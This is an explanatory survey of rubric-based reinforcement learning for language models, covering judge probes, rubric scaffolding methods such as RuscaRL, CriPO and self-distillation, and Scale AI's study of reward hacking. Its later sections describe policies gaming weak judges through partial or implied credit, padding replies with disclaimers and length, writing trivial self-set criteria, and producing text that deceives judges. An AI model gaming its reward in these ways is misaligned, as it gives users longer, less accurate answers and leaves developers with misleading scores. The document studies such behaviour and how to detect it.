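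The largest probe agreed best with GPT-4o on fixed replies but produced the weakest trained policy. Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of rollouts from late in training and found that this probe gave nearly the same score to every reply in a group. The 1.7-billion-parameter probe's scores differed more, which gave GRPO more to learn from. A test on fixed replies can miss this problem because those replies may vary more in quality than four attempts by the same policy.

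By the checkpoint used for the comparison, the small probe had spent 2.33 hours judging and the larger judge 24.98 hours, a 10.7-fold difference. The probe was faster partly because it uses a model with fewer parameters and partly because it doesn't generate text. The complete training run was only about a fifth shorter, at 8 hours 52 minutes compared with 11 hours 12 minutes, because judge calls ran in parallel and generating rollouts and updating the policy still took time.

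A probe may need new labels when the questions change. One trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical rubrics, compared with 0.782 for one trained on medical rubrics. Probes give a separate score for each criterion, but no written reason that a developer could check.

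## Showing the rubric to the model being trained

In most of the training runs described so far, only the judge receives the rubric. The policy's prompt contains just what a user would send, because that is all it will have after deployment. Someone who writes to a chatbot about constant nausea doesn't attach a list of points that a good answer should cover, so the policy has to learn to include those points without being given them. If the list were in its prompt, the policy could earn the reward by working through the items, a skill that wouldn't help it answer users who don't provide a list.

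Hiding the rubric makes less difference when the criteria repeat the user's request. The rubric for the hiking guide requires five to eight hikes because the user requested that many. But a medical rubric may require the model to ask about pregnancy, which the user never mentioned.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025) tested keeping the rubric visible throughout training in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 4,500 HealthBench conversations and tested it on 500 others. The model scored 23.4% before training, 52.0% after training with the rubric hidden, and 36.8% after training with the full rubric in every prompt.

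### Criteria that no reply meets

If the rubric is hidden, the policy may never do what some criteria require, and so never earn a reward for it. Xia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CriPO*, call a criterion "unexplored" when every rollout in a group fails it. They trained small Qwen3 models on Gunjal and colleagues' medical and science questions, with eight rollouts per question. Between 70% and 92% of the questions had at least one unexplored criterion, and the share hardly fell during training.

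A model may be able to meet a criterion that none of its rollouts met. If 5% of its replies would meet the criterion, every rollout will miss it 66% of the time in a group of eight and 44% of the time in a group of 16. Larger groups help in such cases, but not if the model never produces a reply that meets the criterion.

Xia and colleagues also describe suppressed criteria, which some rollouts meet without benefiting from it. In their example, the first two criteria are worth three points each and the others one:

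| Reply | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 | Criterion 4 | Points | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | no | no | 6 | 1.61 |
| B | yes | no | yes | no | 4 | −0.23 |
| C | no | yes | yes | no | 4 | −0.23 |
| D | yes | no | no | no | 3 | −1.15 |

None of the sampled replies meets criterion 4. Replies B and C meet criterion 3, but each misses a three-point criterion and scores below the average. GRPO therefore makes all their tokens less likely, including those that met criterion 3.

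During GRPO training, 25% to 30% of the medical questions and 6% to 8% of the science questions had a suppressed criterion. (An earlier abstract of the paper, *Enhancing Rubric-based RL via Self-Distillation* (2026), put the share at over 57%.) Some of this suppression is due to chance within a small group and should even out over many groups, but some reflects a real conflict between criteria. About a quarter of the suppressed criteria that Xia and colleagues classified concerned conciseness, and a short reply often misses points that a long one covers.

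### Scaffolding that disappears: RuscaRL

Zhou and colleagues borrow the idea of scaffolding from education, where a teacher supports a learner through a task and withdraws the support as the learner improves. Their method, RuscaRL, shows part of the rubric to some of the rollouts. Rollout i in a group of G receives this share of the criteria:

λᵢ(t) = (G − i)/(G − 1) · 1/(1 + e^(α(t − t₀)))

Here t is training progress, from 0 to 1. With eight rollouts and a rubric of 14 criteria, the first rollout initially gets all 14, the second gets 12, and so on down to none for the eighth. The judge grades every rollout against the full rubric. If only the rollouts with a hint meet a difficult criterion, GRPO can learn from the difference within the group.

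The second factor removes the scaffolding. For Qwen2.5-7B, Zhou and colleagues set α to 125 and t₀ to 0.2. The policy gets over 99% of the scaffolding until 16% of the way through training, half at 20%, and less than 1% after 24%. It therefore trains with hints for about the first fifth of the run and with almost none for the last three-quarters, although they describe the withdrawal as gradual. Slower schedules worked less well.

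The scaffolded prompt lists points to include and points to avoid. It also tells the policy not to mention them and warns that revealing the criteria "would be considered cheating".

One technical choice turned out to be crucial. GRPO weights each token by ρ, the ratio of its new probability to its old one. In RuscaRL, the policy samples the token with criteria in the prompt but must learn to write it without them. The mathematically correct ratio is therefore

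ρ = π_new(token | question) / π_old(token | question, criteria)

Suppose a hint about pregnancy raises the probability of the token that begins the question from 0.01 to 0.5. The ratio starts at 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the update gives this token 2% of its normal weight, even though the hint was meant to teach the model to produce it. Zhou and colleagues compute both probabilities without the criteria, so the ratio starts at 1 and the token gets full weight.

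This formula no longer properly corrects for how the policy sampled the text, but the model trained with it scored 56.4% on HealthBench, compared with 44.8% for the correct ratio, which reportedly has high variance. Hiding the rubric during training gave 52.0%, so showing it helped only with the less rigorous formula.

RuscaRL also improved on a hidden rubric for two stronger models:

| Model | Before training | Hidden rubric | RuscaRL |
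|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 23.4% | 52.0% | 56.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 40.2% | 49.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 46.9% | 53.3% | 61.1% |

Qwen3-32B judged the replies during training, and GPT-4.1 judged those in the test. Replacing the training judge with a faster Qwen model lowered RuscaRL's result for Qwen2.5-7B from 56.4% to 48.9%, although the two training judges agreed with human experts almost equally well. The choice of training judge affected this model's result more than the scaffolding did.

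A simpler way to expose the policy to good answers is to train it to imitate them before reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B scored 55.5% after imitating answers that GPT-4.1 wrote with the help of the rubrics and then training with a hidden rubric. Adding scaffolding to the second stage raised the score only to 56.9%.

### What goes wrong when the hints are gone

Xia and colleagues object that scaffolding creates a mismatch between training and use. A model writes each token as a continuation of its own earlier text. When shown the criteria during training, it writes a better opening than it would without them, and learns to continue from that opening. In use, without the criteria, it may leave something out of the first paragraph and then have to continue from text unlike what it trained on.

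The objection applies fully when the rubric stays in the prompt throughout training, and may help explain the score of 36.8%. It is weaker against RuscaRL, where the model trains without hints most of the time and so learns to continue from its own openings. In Xia and colleagues' own comparison on Qwen3-4B, RuscaRL came second, 1.2 points behind their method.

### A teacher that reads the rubric

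Another way to avoid the mismatch is to let the policy write without the rubric and use the rubric only to correct what it wrote. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) does this without a judge. It uses distillation, which trains a student model to match a teacher model's predictions. The student is the policy, and the teacher is a frozen copy of the same model with the rubric in its prompt.

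The student writes one reply from the question alone. At each token, the teacher receives the question, the rubric and the student's text so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's by minimizing

L = (1/T) · Σₜ D(π_S(· | q, y₍<t₎), π_T(· | q, R, y₍<t₎))

where q is the question, R the rubric and y₍<t₎ the student's text before token t. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. A cap limits the largest differences.

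Suppose the student has advised someone with a headache to rest and drink water, and the rubric requires a warning about stroke. The teacher will likely assign a high probability to a word that begins such a warning, and the student learns to do the same at that point. GRPO would have given every token in the reply the same advantage.

Rezaei and colleagues trained four Qwen models on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science questions from RubricHub, a collection of prompts with rubrics. For comparison, they trained the same models with GRPO, using 16 rollouts per question and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The table gives gains in percentage points on RubricHub questions, including the gain an untrained model makes when it simply receives the rubric:

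| Model | Medical: rubric in prompt | Medical: distillation | Medical: GRPO | Science: rubric in prompt | Science: distillation | Science: GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 44.0 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 31.0 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0 | 11.9 | 10.4 | 35.0 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 46.2 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 35.4 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.1 | 7.9 | 4.0 | 32.1 | 4.3 | 1.7 |

Distillation made no judge calls during training and did about as well as GRPO, which needed about 1.0 million for the medical questions and 1.6 million for the science questions. With a better judge, gpt-oss-120b, GRPO did better on science, bringing Qwen2.5-7B to 39.2%, compared with 35.9% for distillation. The two methods scored nearly the same on the medical questions.

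Once the rubric was removed, the trained models lost most of the benefit of seeing it, keeping about 20% in medicine and 11% in science. These shares are approximate because the gains from seeing the rubric were measured with a different judge and different questions. Part of the loss is unavoidable. One rubric in the data has 30 criteria for a question about a rare form of paralysis, and nobody could infer all of them from the question. Without the rubric, the student can at best learn what rubrics for such questions usually require. A related measurement, the self-internalization gap, uses the policy's response to the rubric to detect reward hacking.

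Distillation also produced fewer false statements than GRPO. Rezaei and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract and check the medical claims in Qwen2.5-7B's replies to 300 HealthBench prompts. Under GRPO, the number of claims per reply rose from about 16 to 38, and the share that were false rose from 31% to 45%. Under distillation, the figures rose to 26 claims and 35%. GPT-5.4 checked the claims without looking anything up, so the difference between the methods is more reliable than the percentages.

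For models that reason before answering, Rezaei and colleagues train only on the final answer, which improved the results by two to four points. The teachers are instructed in their prompt not to refer to the criteria, but over 70% of their medical reasoning texts did, with remarks such as "That's criterion 2." A student that copied these texts would learn to refer to criteria it hasn't been given.

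### When distillation fails

Xia and colleagues got a much worse result from a similar method. When they trained Qwen3-4B to match the predictions it made with the full rubric in view, its HealthBench score fell from 65.7% to 55.8%. In Rezaei and colleagues' medical runs, HealthBench scores rose for three of the four models and did not fall for the fourth.

The formula for the divergence doesn't explain the conflict, because Xia and colleagues tried four versions, including Jensen–Shannon, and all lost at least eight points on HealthBench. The training rubrics and the teachers also differ, but nobody has tested which difference matters. Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics average 7.5 criteria, while two that Rezaei and colleagues print have 23 and 30, and a student trained with short rubrics may learn to leave out things that HealthBench rewards. Rezaei and colleagues also freeze their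 teacher, whereas in Xia and colleagues' formula the teacher changes along with the student.

### CriPO: hints only for what is missing

CriPO keeps GRPO with a hidden rubric and adds distillation only where the reward fails. For unexplored criteria, it gives the best rollout in the group to a teacher, which is the policy itself with a different prompt. That prompt includes up to three of the missing criteria and asks for a revision. The policy then learns from the tokens where the teacher's predictions differ most from its own.

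For a suppressed criterion, the software does the opposite and instructs the teacher to remove whatever meets the criterion in a below-average rollout. Tokens that the teacher then gives a probability under 10% probably helped to meet the criterion. The software selects at most ten of these tokens and changes their negative advantage to 0, so that GRPO no longer discourages them. If no above-average rollout meets the criterion, the software gives them an advantage of 0.1 instead.

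This search is imprecise. Line breaks, punctuation and other formatting made up 44% of the selected tokens, and medical or other subject content only 22%. If a criterion is to avoid a mistake, there may be no token to find. Still, the search worked better than chance, since choosing the same number of tokens at random instead lowered the score on medical questions from 63.1% to 61.6%.

Xia and colleagues trained on 15,658 medical and 10,874 science questions from Gunjal and colleagues' data. Qwen3-32B judged responses during training, and GPT-4o-mini graded the tests. HeRL, one of the methods they compared, shows the policy its failed attempts and the criteria they missed, then has it try again.

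| Training of Qwen3-4B | Average over five tests |
|---|---|
| None | 64.2% |
| Distillation from the full rubric, no reward | 60.1% |
| GRPO, hidden rubric | 69.1% |
| HeRL | 70.7% |
| RuscaRL | 71.2% |
| CriPO | 72.4% |

CriPO still beat GRPO when Xia and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. Its smaller lead over RuscaRL comes from single runs. CriPO was also much faster than RuscaRL, taking 18.6 hours on average compared with 27.5, because RuscaRL's hints made the policy write longer replies. GRPO took 17.4 hours.

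Switching from GRPO to DAPO, a change unrelated to rubrics, helped even more than CriPO. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that lets the probability of a rewarded token rise further in each update and drops the penalty for drifting from the original model. On the medical questions, with Qwen3-32B as the test judge, GRPO scored 57.8%, CriPO 63.1%, DAPO 66.8%, and DAPO combined with CriPO 68.4%. A developer worried about unexplored criteria might therefore try changing the update rule first.

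Xia and colleagues also tested whether a model can meet a criterion once it is shown that criterion. They showed the teacher the criteria that the policy's reply had missed, had it revise the reply, and kept the best of four attempts. These revisions met 43% to 64% of the missed criteria, depending on the model and subject. The rest may require knowledge the model doesn't have, or the model and the judge may interpret them differently.

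Little of that ability carried over to the policy after training. Medical questions that still had unexplored criteria averaged 3.01 of them with GRPO and 2.85 with GRPO plus the hints. The share of questions with any unexplored criteria fell by another 2.8 percentage points in medicine and 5.5 in science.

### A model that writes its own rubric

The mismatch disappears altogether if the model can produce a rubric in use. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, train a model to write a list of criteria and then an answer that follows it. The model never sees the reference rubric, which only the judge receives. The reward has three parts:

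R = 0.3·R_reference + 0.5·R_own + 0.2·R_format

R_reference is the weighted share of the reference criteria that the answer meets, and R_own is the same for the model's own criteria. In both, a firm requirement counts twice as much as a general principle.

R_own invites an obvious trick. A model that writes "the answer is in English" as its only criterion can meet its whole rubric without effort. R_format is meant to prevent this. If the software can separate the rubric from the answer, it is

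R_format = max(0, 1 − |n − 10|/5)

where n is the number of criteria. The value is 1 for ten criteria and 0 for five or fewer.

But this only stops a model from writing too few criteria. Ten trivial ones still earn full marks, so the reward can favor a worse answer. Suppose a model's answer meets all ten of its own trivial criteria but only 40% of the reference rubric. Its reward is 0.12 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.82. With ten demanding criteria, and an answer that meets 70% of both its own rubric and the reference rubric, it would earn 0.21 + 0.35 + 0.2 = 0.76.

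Yu and colleagues tested the rule by removing the count from R_format. On EvalAgent, a benchmark of open-ended tasks with expert criteria, the average rubric shrank from 8.3 criteria to 4.5, and the score fell from 50.1% to 45.6%. The model began to merge several requirements into a few broad criteria.

The policy was Qwen3-8B-Base. It first imitated 5,000 examples from Gemini 2.5 Flash, then trained with DAPO on 27,000 prompts from OpenRubrics, a dataset of instructions with rubrics. A specially trained 8-billion-parameter model judged the answers. The baseline reasoned freely before answering, and its reward came from the reference rubric alone.

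The instruction score below averages three benchmarks, IFEval, IFBench and InfoBench. The last column shows how accurately another Qwen model chose between answers when it used the trained model's rubrics.

| Model writes first | Reward from | Instruction score | EvalAgent | Accuracy of a judge using its rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free reasoning | reference rubric | 54.0 | 40.0 | not tested |
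| Own rubric | reference rubric | 56.8 | 47.8 | 74.6 |
| Own rubric | own rubric | 57.2 | 43.0 | 68.1 |
| Own rubric | both | 57.9 | 50.1 | 73.6 |

Writing a rubric first helped even when the rubric didn't affect the reward, and it took fewer tokens than free reasoning, an average of 231 compared with 401. Rewarding the model only for meeting its own rubric worked surprisingly well on the instruction benchmarks, but made its rubrics less useful to a judge. Before reinforcement learning, a judge using the model's rubrics was 71.7% accurate. Yu and colleagues interpret the later rubrics as private reminders that suit the model's own writing. The decline could also reflect a drift toward easier criteria, which they didn't measure.

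A self-written rubric can't help with a requirement the model doesn't think of. On EvalAgent, the model trained with both rewards wrote rubrics that covered only 43.6% of the experts' criteria, up from 31.5% for the base model.

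## Reward hacking under a rubric: Scale AI's study

A policy can exploit a rubric-based reward in two ways. The judge may credit a criterion that the reply doesn't meet, as RIFL's judge did when a reply contained self-praise. Or the judge may apply every criterion correctly while the rubric omits something important, as with the reply that names Paris but places it in Asia. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI measured judge error and rubric gaps separately. The team includes Gunjal, the first author of "Rubrics as Rewards".

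### Two training judges and a reference panel

Mahmoud and colleagues trained the policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with GRPO on either medical or science questions, with 16 rollouts per question. They ran each domain once with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B), for four runs in total. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then graded replies from successive checkpoints, but its verdicts were not used in training.

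The rubrics came from *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) and were written by models. Several models propose criteria after reading a sample reply, and a merging step removes repeats. A model then compares two excellent replies and adds criteria for whatever makes them exceptional. Medical rubrics average over 30 criteria.

The training judges and the panel used the same prompt. Each judge graded the whole rubric in one call and wrote an explanation before each verdict. The prompt required a verdict of "false" if a reply failed any part of a criterion, but it didn't require a reply to include every example listed after "such as".

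To choose the training judges, Mahmoud and colleagues compared candidates with the panel's majority verdict on the untrained model's replies to 1,000 medical and 1,000 science questions:

| Judge | Agreement: medicine | Agreement: science | Wrongly accepted: medicine | Wrongly accepted: science | Wrongly rejected: medicine | Wrongly rejected: science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 92.1% | 4.8% | 5.5% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
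| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.4% | 90.8% | 5.0% | 5.7% | 4.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 75.8% | 10.3% | 19.8% | 6.8% | 4.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 61.9% | 67.5% | 37.1% | 31.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |

Each panel member agreed with the other two on 95% to 97% of verdicts. All four candidates in the table wrongly accepted more criteria than they wrongly rejected, and wrong acceptances are the errors a policy can exploit.

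The error percentages look small because they are shares of all verdicts. The panel gave the untrained model about 25% of the available medical reward. If the model also met about 25% of the criteria, GPT-4o-mini would have credited about 18% of all criteria correctly and 10% wrongly, so more than a third of the credit it gave would have been wrong before training began.

### The exploitation rate

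Mahmoud and colleagues' main measure looks only at criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the previous checkpoint. The exploitation rate is the share of these, by weight, that the whole panel rejects:

exploitation rate = Σⱼ wⱼnⱼpⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼnⱼ

Here wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, nⱼ is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but didn't at the last checkpoint, and pⱼ is 1 if all three panel members reject it. Otherwise, nⱼ and pⱼ are each 0.

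Suppose the judge newly credits three criteria, with weights of 5, 3 and 2. All three panel members accept the criterion worth 5 and reject the one worth 3, but only two reject the one worth 2. The rate is 3/10, or 30%, because a criterion counts as exploited only if all three members reject it.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. By the end, most of the policy's apparent new progress on the rubric was not recognized by any panel member. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science.

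The rise is better evidence of reward hacking than the level. By the rough estimate above, about 36% of GPT-4o-mini's medical credit was wrong at the start, close to the first measured rate of 39%. The same estimate for GPT-OSS-120B gives 18%, in the middle of the range where its measured rate stayed throughout training. Ordinary mistakes could explain nearly all of the strong judge's medical rate, but they can't explain a 26-point rise while the weak judge stayed the same. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which also compares a training judge with a stronger one, does not interpret the size of the gap between them, because a constant bias would shift the whole curve.

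Larger policies exploited the weak judge too. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained 14- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on the medical questions, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. The larger models earned more reward from the panel, so they learned to meet more of the rubrics' criteria while also receiving undeserved credit.

### How the judge gave undeserved credit

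For each exploited criterion, GPT-5.4 read the training judge's explanation and the panel's objections, then summarized the judge's mistake in one sentence that left out the medical or scientific content. A smaller model sorted these sentences into three types.

One of the study's medical criteria can illustrate all three. It requires a reply to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. These replies are invented:

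- **Compound criteria partly met (36.0%).** The reply says that plasma increases more than red cells but doesn't mention dilution. The judge finds one required part and credits the whole criterion.
- **Implied content counted as stated (34.6%).** The reply says that hemoglobin concentration normally falls in pregnancy even though the body makes more red cells. A knowledgeable reader can infer that plasma must have increased more, but the reply never says so.
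- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The reply says that pregnant women need more iron. This is true and on a related subject, but it is a different claim.

Partial credit was the most common type of mistake, even though the judge's prompt explicitly prohibited it. Splitting compound criteria into single requirements would remove some of these mistakes, but it wouldn't stop a judge from giving credit for something a response only implies.

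The percentages are approximate because a language model, GPT-5.4, assigned the categories, and the categories overlap. A missing explanation, for example, can count either as an unmet part of a criterion or as something the judge inferred. GPT-5.4 was also a member of the panel, so it was explaining disagreements that involved its own judgments.

### An outside check on HealthBench

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, with GPT-4.1 applying the physicians' criteria:

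| Training step | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 350 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

Under the weak judge, the score on this test peaked at step 200, halfway through training, and then fell while the training reward kept rising. The paper reports that the decline erased 25% of the improvement, but its figures work out to 19%. The final policy still scored well above the untrained model.

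Other experiments support using a better judge but don't show that agreement with a panel is enough to find one. When Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on RubricHub's medical questions, it scored 66.2 on HealthBench with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge and 60.3 with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) compared a dozen judges. On the hard part of HealthBench, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen3 8B agreed about equally well with stronger judges, each with an F1 of about 0.76. Training with Gemma produced one of the best policies, but the policy trained with Qwen3 8B scored lower than it had before training. The reason is unclear because Plesner and colleagues didn't test specifically for reward hacking. Judges that make equally many mistakes on fixed replies can still differ in whether a policy can learn to provoke those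 mistakes.

HealthBench scores also depend on length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) applies a correction introduced with HealthBench Professional, a later version of the benchmark for clinicians:

s_adjusted = s − c(ℓ − 2000)

where s is the score and ℓ is the reply's length in characters. The constant c is 0.0000294 for HealthBench Professional and 0.0000784 for HealthBench Hard.

In another of Mahmoud and colleagues' HealthBench evaluations, training raised the score from 0.212 to 0.308 while the average reply grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters. The smaller constant would remove about 0.040 of the 0.096 gain, and the larger one would remove all of it. Neither constant was chosen for the standard version of HealthBench, so these figures only indicate roughly how much the gain depends on accepting longer replies.

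### The self-internalization gap

Running a panel of three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a warning signal that needs no judge. It measures how differently the policy writes with and without the rubric in its prompt. If the policy is learning the rubrics' criteria from training, this difference should shrink.

At each checkpoint, the policy receives a question x and its rubric R and writes a reply y. The software then calculates how probable the same policy finds that reply with the rubric and without it. Per token, the gap is

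Δ = average of (1/|y|) · [log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, R)]

where |y| is the number of tokens in the reply. Δ is normally negative, because the policy wrote the reply with the rubric in view. It rises toward 0 as the policy becomes more likely to write such replies unprompted.

Suppose the rubric requires a warning about stroke. The policy gives the first token of the warning a probability of 0.4 with the rubric in the prompt and 0.04 without it. That token contributes log(0.04/0.4), or about −2.3. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.2 and the other stays at 0.4, the contribution becomes about −0.7. Rezaei and colleagues' distillation method directly reduces a similar difference, while Scale AI's study only measures the difference.

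Δ could also rise if the policy became worse at using the rubric. To rule this out, the panel graded replies written with the rubric. In the medical run with the weak judge, these replies scored between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint tested, while replies written without the rubric never scored above 0.38.

Longer replies don't explain the results either. Medical replies became 4.1 times as long under the weak judge and 2.8 times as long under the strong judge. If length alone were closing the gap, the gap should have closed more under the weak judge, but there it stopped closing and widened again.

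A developer can use the gap as a stopping signal by keeping the checkpoint where Δ is highest. The table shows where it peaked in the medical runs with the weak judge:

| Policy | Highest Δ | Highest panel reward |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | step 250 | step 250 |
| 14 billion parameters | step 200 | step 200 |
| 32 billion parameters | step 325 | step 400 |

Checkpoints chosen by Δ had a panel reward at most 0.13 percentage points below the best checkpoint's. Those chosen by the training judge's reward, which kept rising almost to the end of training, fell 0.45 to 1.81 points short. Across the four main runs, the correlation between Δ and the panel's reward was between 0.91 and 0.97.

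The benefit is real but modest, since even the worst choice lost less than two points. The exact match at step 250 is also less impressive than it looks, because the panel's reward hardly changed between step 250 (0.3789) and step 350 (0.3792), according to another table in the paper.

A more basic limit is that Δ can't measure anything the rubric omits, because it compares the policy with a version of itself that is trying to satisfy the rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept closing, which suggested healthy training, but grades from judges without the rubric contradicted this.

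### Better by the rubric, worse without it

Mahmoud and colleagues compared the final medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained model on 500 prompts. The three panel models judged each pair of replies with and without the rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they did not.

For the comparison without a rubric, each judge scored both replies from 1 to 7 on five qualities and then gave an overall score. The judges saw every pair in both orders to reduce position bias. The last column shows the changes when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench:

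| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness clearly improved. The reversal was much weaker on HealthBench, where the judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model on 57% of the prompts for which neither comparison ended in a tie.

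Training with a stronger judge reduced the damage. In medicine, the overall score given by GPT-5.4 fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Still, even the science policy trained with the strong judge won only 37.6% of comparisons with the model it started from.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found the same reversal with a different training judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They used the same starting model and the same prompt for judging without a rubric, with questions from RubricHub. Their policy met 35.7% of the medical rubrics, up from 22.6% before training, but GPT-5.4 preferred it to the untrained model on only 3.1% of medical prompts and 38.6% of science prompts. The average medical answer grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters.

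### Why a correct verdict can reward a worse reply

Mahmoud and colleagues looked for an explanation in the rubrics. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria by what the judge has to check. Presence-based criteria, which reward a reply for containing something, made up 90.2% of the total weight, while absence-based criteria, which penalize errors or unwanted content, made up 8.6%. A few criteria fit neither group. RubricHub's method of building rubrics may contribute to the imbalance, since its last step looks for what the best replies contain and adds it to the rubric.

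During training with the strong judge, the share of presence-based criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The share of absence-based criteria it met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor, which a policy can repeat in almost any medical reply without learning any medicine.

HealthBench is more balanced, with 76.1% of the weight on presence, but negative points don't always discourage extra text. *OPD Before RL* (2026) prints three HealthBench criteria for a user whose neck hurts from looking down at a phone. A reply earns nine points for telling the user how to relieve the strain and improve their posture, and six for suggesting calls instead of texts. It loses five for not advising the user to seek help if numbness or other symptoms develop, so avoiding the penalty also requires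 writing more.

Longer replies also give a policy more opportunities to be wrong. Mahmoud and colleagues extracted the factual claims from replies to 200 prompts at eight checkpoints, and compared replies only with others to the same prompt so that difficult questions wouldn't distort the result. Replies that met more presence-based criteria tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20), but the correlation with the share of claims that were false was almost zero. On this evidence, replies that satisfy more of the rubric contain more errors mainly because they contain more claims.

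A rubric can detect an error only if some criterion covers it. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested this without training a policy. They took medical answers by OpenAI's o3, had another model insert one error into each, and graded both versions with the same rubric. The scores often stayed the same, in one case despite a hundredfold overdose. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs and judged in about 80% of their reviews that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

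Farrow and colleagues also found that presence-based criteria can help catch errors. In a separate test with RubricHub-style rubrics, criteria that checked specific facts accounted for most of the separation between correct and false answers. If a rubric requires the right starting dose, a reply with the wrong dose fails that criterion. But if the reply adds a false claim about a second drug that the rubric doesn't mention, the score doesn't change.

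### Missing criteria or the wrong sum?

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. It argues that adding up the scores for each criterion causes much of the harm, because a policy can miss the one decision that matters and make up the lost points with easy advice.

The evidence comes from medical training runs that kept the wording of the criteria and changed only the aggregation. Scores are for appropriateness, measured with physicians' criteria that the policy never trained on:

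| Reward | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 |
| Groups of criteria that must all be met | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole rubric | 36.7 |

Changing the aggregation recovered between a third and two-fifths of the loss, so the weighted sum contributes to the problem. Most of the loss remained under both alternatives, though, and missing criteria could explain much of it. The two explanations also overlap. Even if a rubric contained a criterion against burying urgent advice in unnecessary text, a weighted sum could still let the policy make up the lost points on other criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational because they didn't retrain the policy on rubrics with more absence-based criteria.

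### How far to trust the judges

The reference panel isn't ground truth. Mahmoud and colleagues compared its members with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. The scores again average the F1 for met and unmet criteria, here out of 100:

| Judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.7 | 79.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6 | 80.7 |
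| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Panel, when unanimous | 80.5 | 80.3 |

By this test, the strong training judge was as good as the panel, so when the two disagree there is little reason to assume that the panel is right. Some of the 15–28% exploitation under the strong judge may therefore be the panel's mistake. The difference between the weak and strong judges is more reliable, because GPT-4o-mini also did worse against the experts' labels. Mahmoud and colleagues call their exploitation rates a conservative lower bound. Requiring unanimity excludes doubtful cases, but not mistakes that all three models share. The experts graded answers by older GPT-4 models with other rubrics, so their labels don't measure how well the panel judged replies that a policy had optimized.

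Optimized replies may be harder to judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies that learned to earn high scores by writing text that deceived judges, including some judges not used in training. The paper's "gold-standard" judge was GPT-OSS-120B.

Judges without a rubric have biases too. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models rank one another's medical answers, and every model favored its own, with or without grading criteria. That bias shouldn't directly affect Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison, because both replies came from Qwen models. Judges also tend to prefer long answers, but that would have favored the trained model, so it can't explain why the judges chose the shorter replies.

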